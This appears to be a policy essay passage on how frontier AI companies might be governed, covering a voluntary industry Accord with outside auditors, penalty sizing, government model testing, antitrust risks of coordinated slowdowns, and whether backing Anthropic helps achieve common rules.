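The Accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, each company should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to convene independent directors to review its compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

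The value of these audits depends on who does them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the unanswered question "who audits the AI auditors?" a giant loophole. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits, so she would benefit from stricter standards. Her point is still reasonable, because a company that can choose and replace its auditor has some power over what the auditor concludes.

A penalty has to be large enough to make breaking the rule unprofitable. Suppose a rule requires the company in the earlier example to delay its model for three months, which would cost it $2 billion. If evaluators catch half of all violations, complying is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $4 billion. If they catch four-fifths, the fine has to exceed $2.5 billion. Better evaluators therefore reduce the penalty a government needs, but they can't replace it. Under the Accord, a violator risks only its reputation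 and perhaps a stricter law later.

Even compulsory testing can be a weak restraint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a company could release its model if the evaluation wasn't ready by a deadline, so the rule would restrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and equipment to keep up. The institute suggests that, because there are roughly five frontier companies to assess, the government could do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

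A stronger regulator brings back the danger of a seizure of power, this time by the government. The Center for American Progress argues that a separate federal framework for testing models is voluntary in name only. It says that Trump can in effect decide when companies release their models and who gets early access, under secret White House standards. A president with that power could help a favoured company or punish a critic. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block models only over four kinds of danger, and would add protections against political favouritism. Courts and Congress would have to enforce those protections against the government.

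### Competition law and the charge of protecting incumbents

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, which forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June, after Anthropic suggested that the world should have the option of a coordinated and verified pause. In September Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

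According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The subscribers would normally have to show that the companies agreed, since several executives can express the same opinion independently. But even a weak case can discourage companies from meeting to discuss limits on the speed of AI development.

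A law avoids much of this problem. American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask for legislation, even if the law would reduce competition, and a company that obeys a speed limit set by law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Informal government support gives less protection. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the head of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, helps lead the task force behind the Accord. The commission is therefore unlikely to challenge the Accord, but private customers can still sue.

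The lawsuit and the charge of regulatory capture reflect a similar suspicion, that a slowdown would mainly help the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should set its own pace. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal.

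Some rules would favour large companies. If an audit costs $20 million, Anthropic could pay for it with about two hours of sales, while a company with annual sales of $40 million would need six months of sales. Secrecy can have a similar effect. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes discontent among smaller developers after the White House settled its voluntary framework with the leading companies and didn't publish it.

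Legislators can avoid much of this by applying costly rules only to the most capable models. Limits on the speed of AI development are harder to design. If every company has to slow down by the same proportion, their order stays roughly the same, which suits the leader. A limit that applies only at the frontier lets rivals catch up. It gives incumbents less protection and prevents any company from having exclusive access for long, but it also takes away the lead that a careful company might have used.

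### Does a careful leader make agreement more likely?

The main practical argument for backing a company is that a person can do it without anyone else's consent, and it starts to help immediately. A common rule for all companies reduces no risk unless it is adopted, which requires competitors or legislators to agree on what to limit. The rule then needs evaluators who can detect violations and an authority willing to punish them. An international rule would also need China's participation.

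Defenders of Anthropic can argue that its position makes such agreements easier to reach. Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, and they probably would not have done so if it had come from a small company or a charity. The Accord, signed about two weeks later, called for outside auditors, which Amodei presents as similar to a step Anthropic had already taken. But the Accord also followed a series of alarming safety failures across the industry, and its auditors needn't have the daily access he proposed, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic contributed.

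Anthropic has also weakened proposed rules. It persuaded legislators to remove a new government body, the Frontier Model Division, from California's SB 1047, arguing that the division's mandate was too vague and that it might harm innovation. The division could only have advised the state's attorney general and could not have imposed fines. Saunders criticises Anthropic's part in this change. He thinks a responsible company would have tried to improve the division, because governments need their own experts to judge companies' decisions. He considers OpenAI's opposition to the bill much worse.

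A prominent company can also make its cause less popular. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Some legislators may be more willing to support a rule that doesn't come from the company most likely to benefit.

Voters may have more influence than any company. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that Democrats take control of Congress in January after an election in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI, though the White House may resist a new law. Legislators can start from an existing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create federal oversight of frontier AI. Supporters who don't want to choose a company can campaign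 for such laws. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026) describes Team Human, a new public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

A US law limiting AI development might be useful even before China agrees to any limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower progress in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable American models to learn from. If so, legislators could start with American companies and try to extend the limits abroad later. But the United States would lose some of its lead if Chinese companies relied less on American models than the argument assumes.

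If the goal is agreement on a common rule, a careful company may not need to be first. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei's "Race to the Top" can also work from second or joint first place, so Anthropic has less reason to also race for superintelligence. Supporters who mainly want a common rule would gain little by pushing Anthropic further ahead, and they could ask it to support stronger laws in return for the help they already give.
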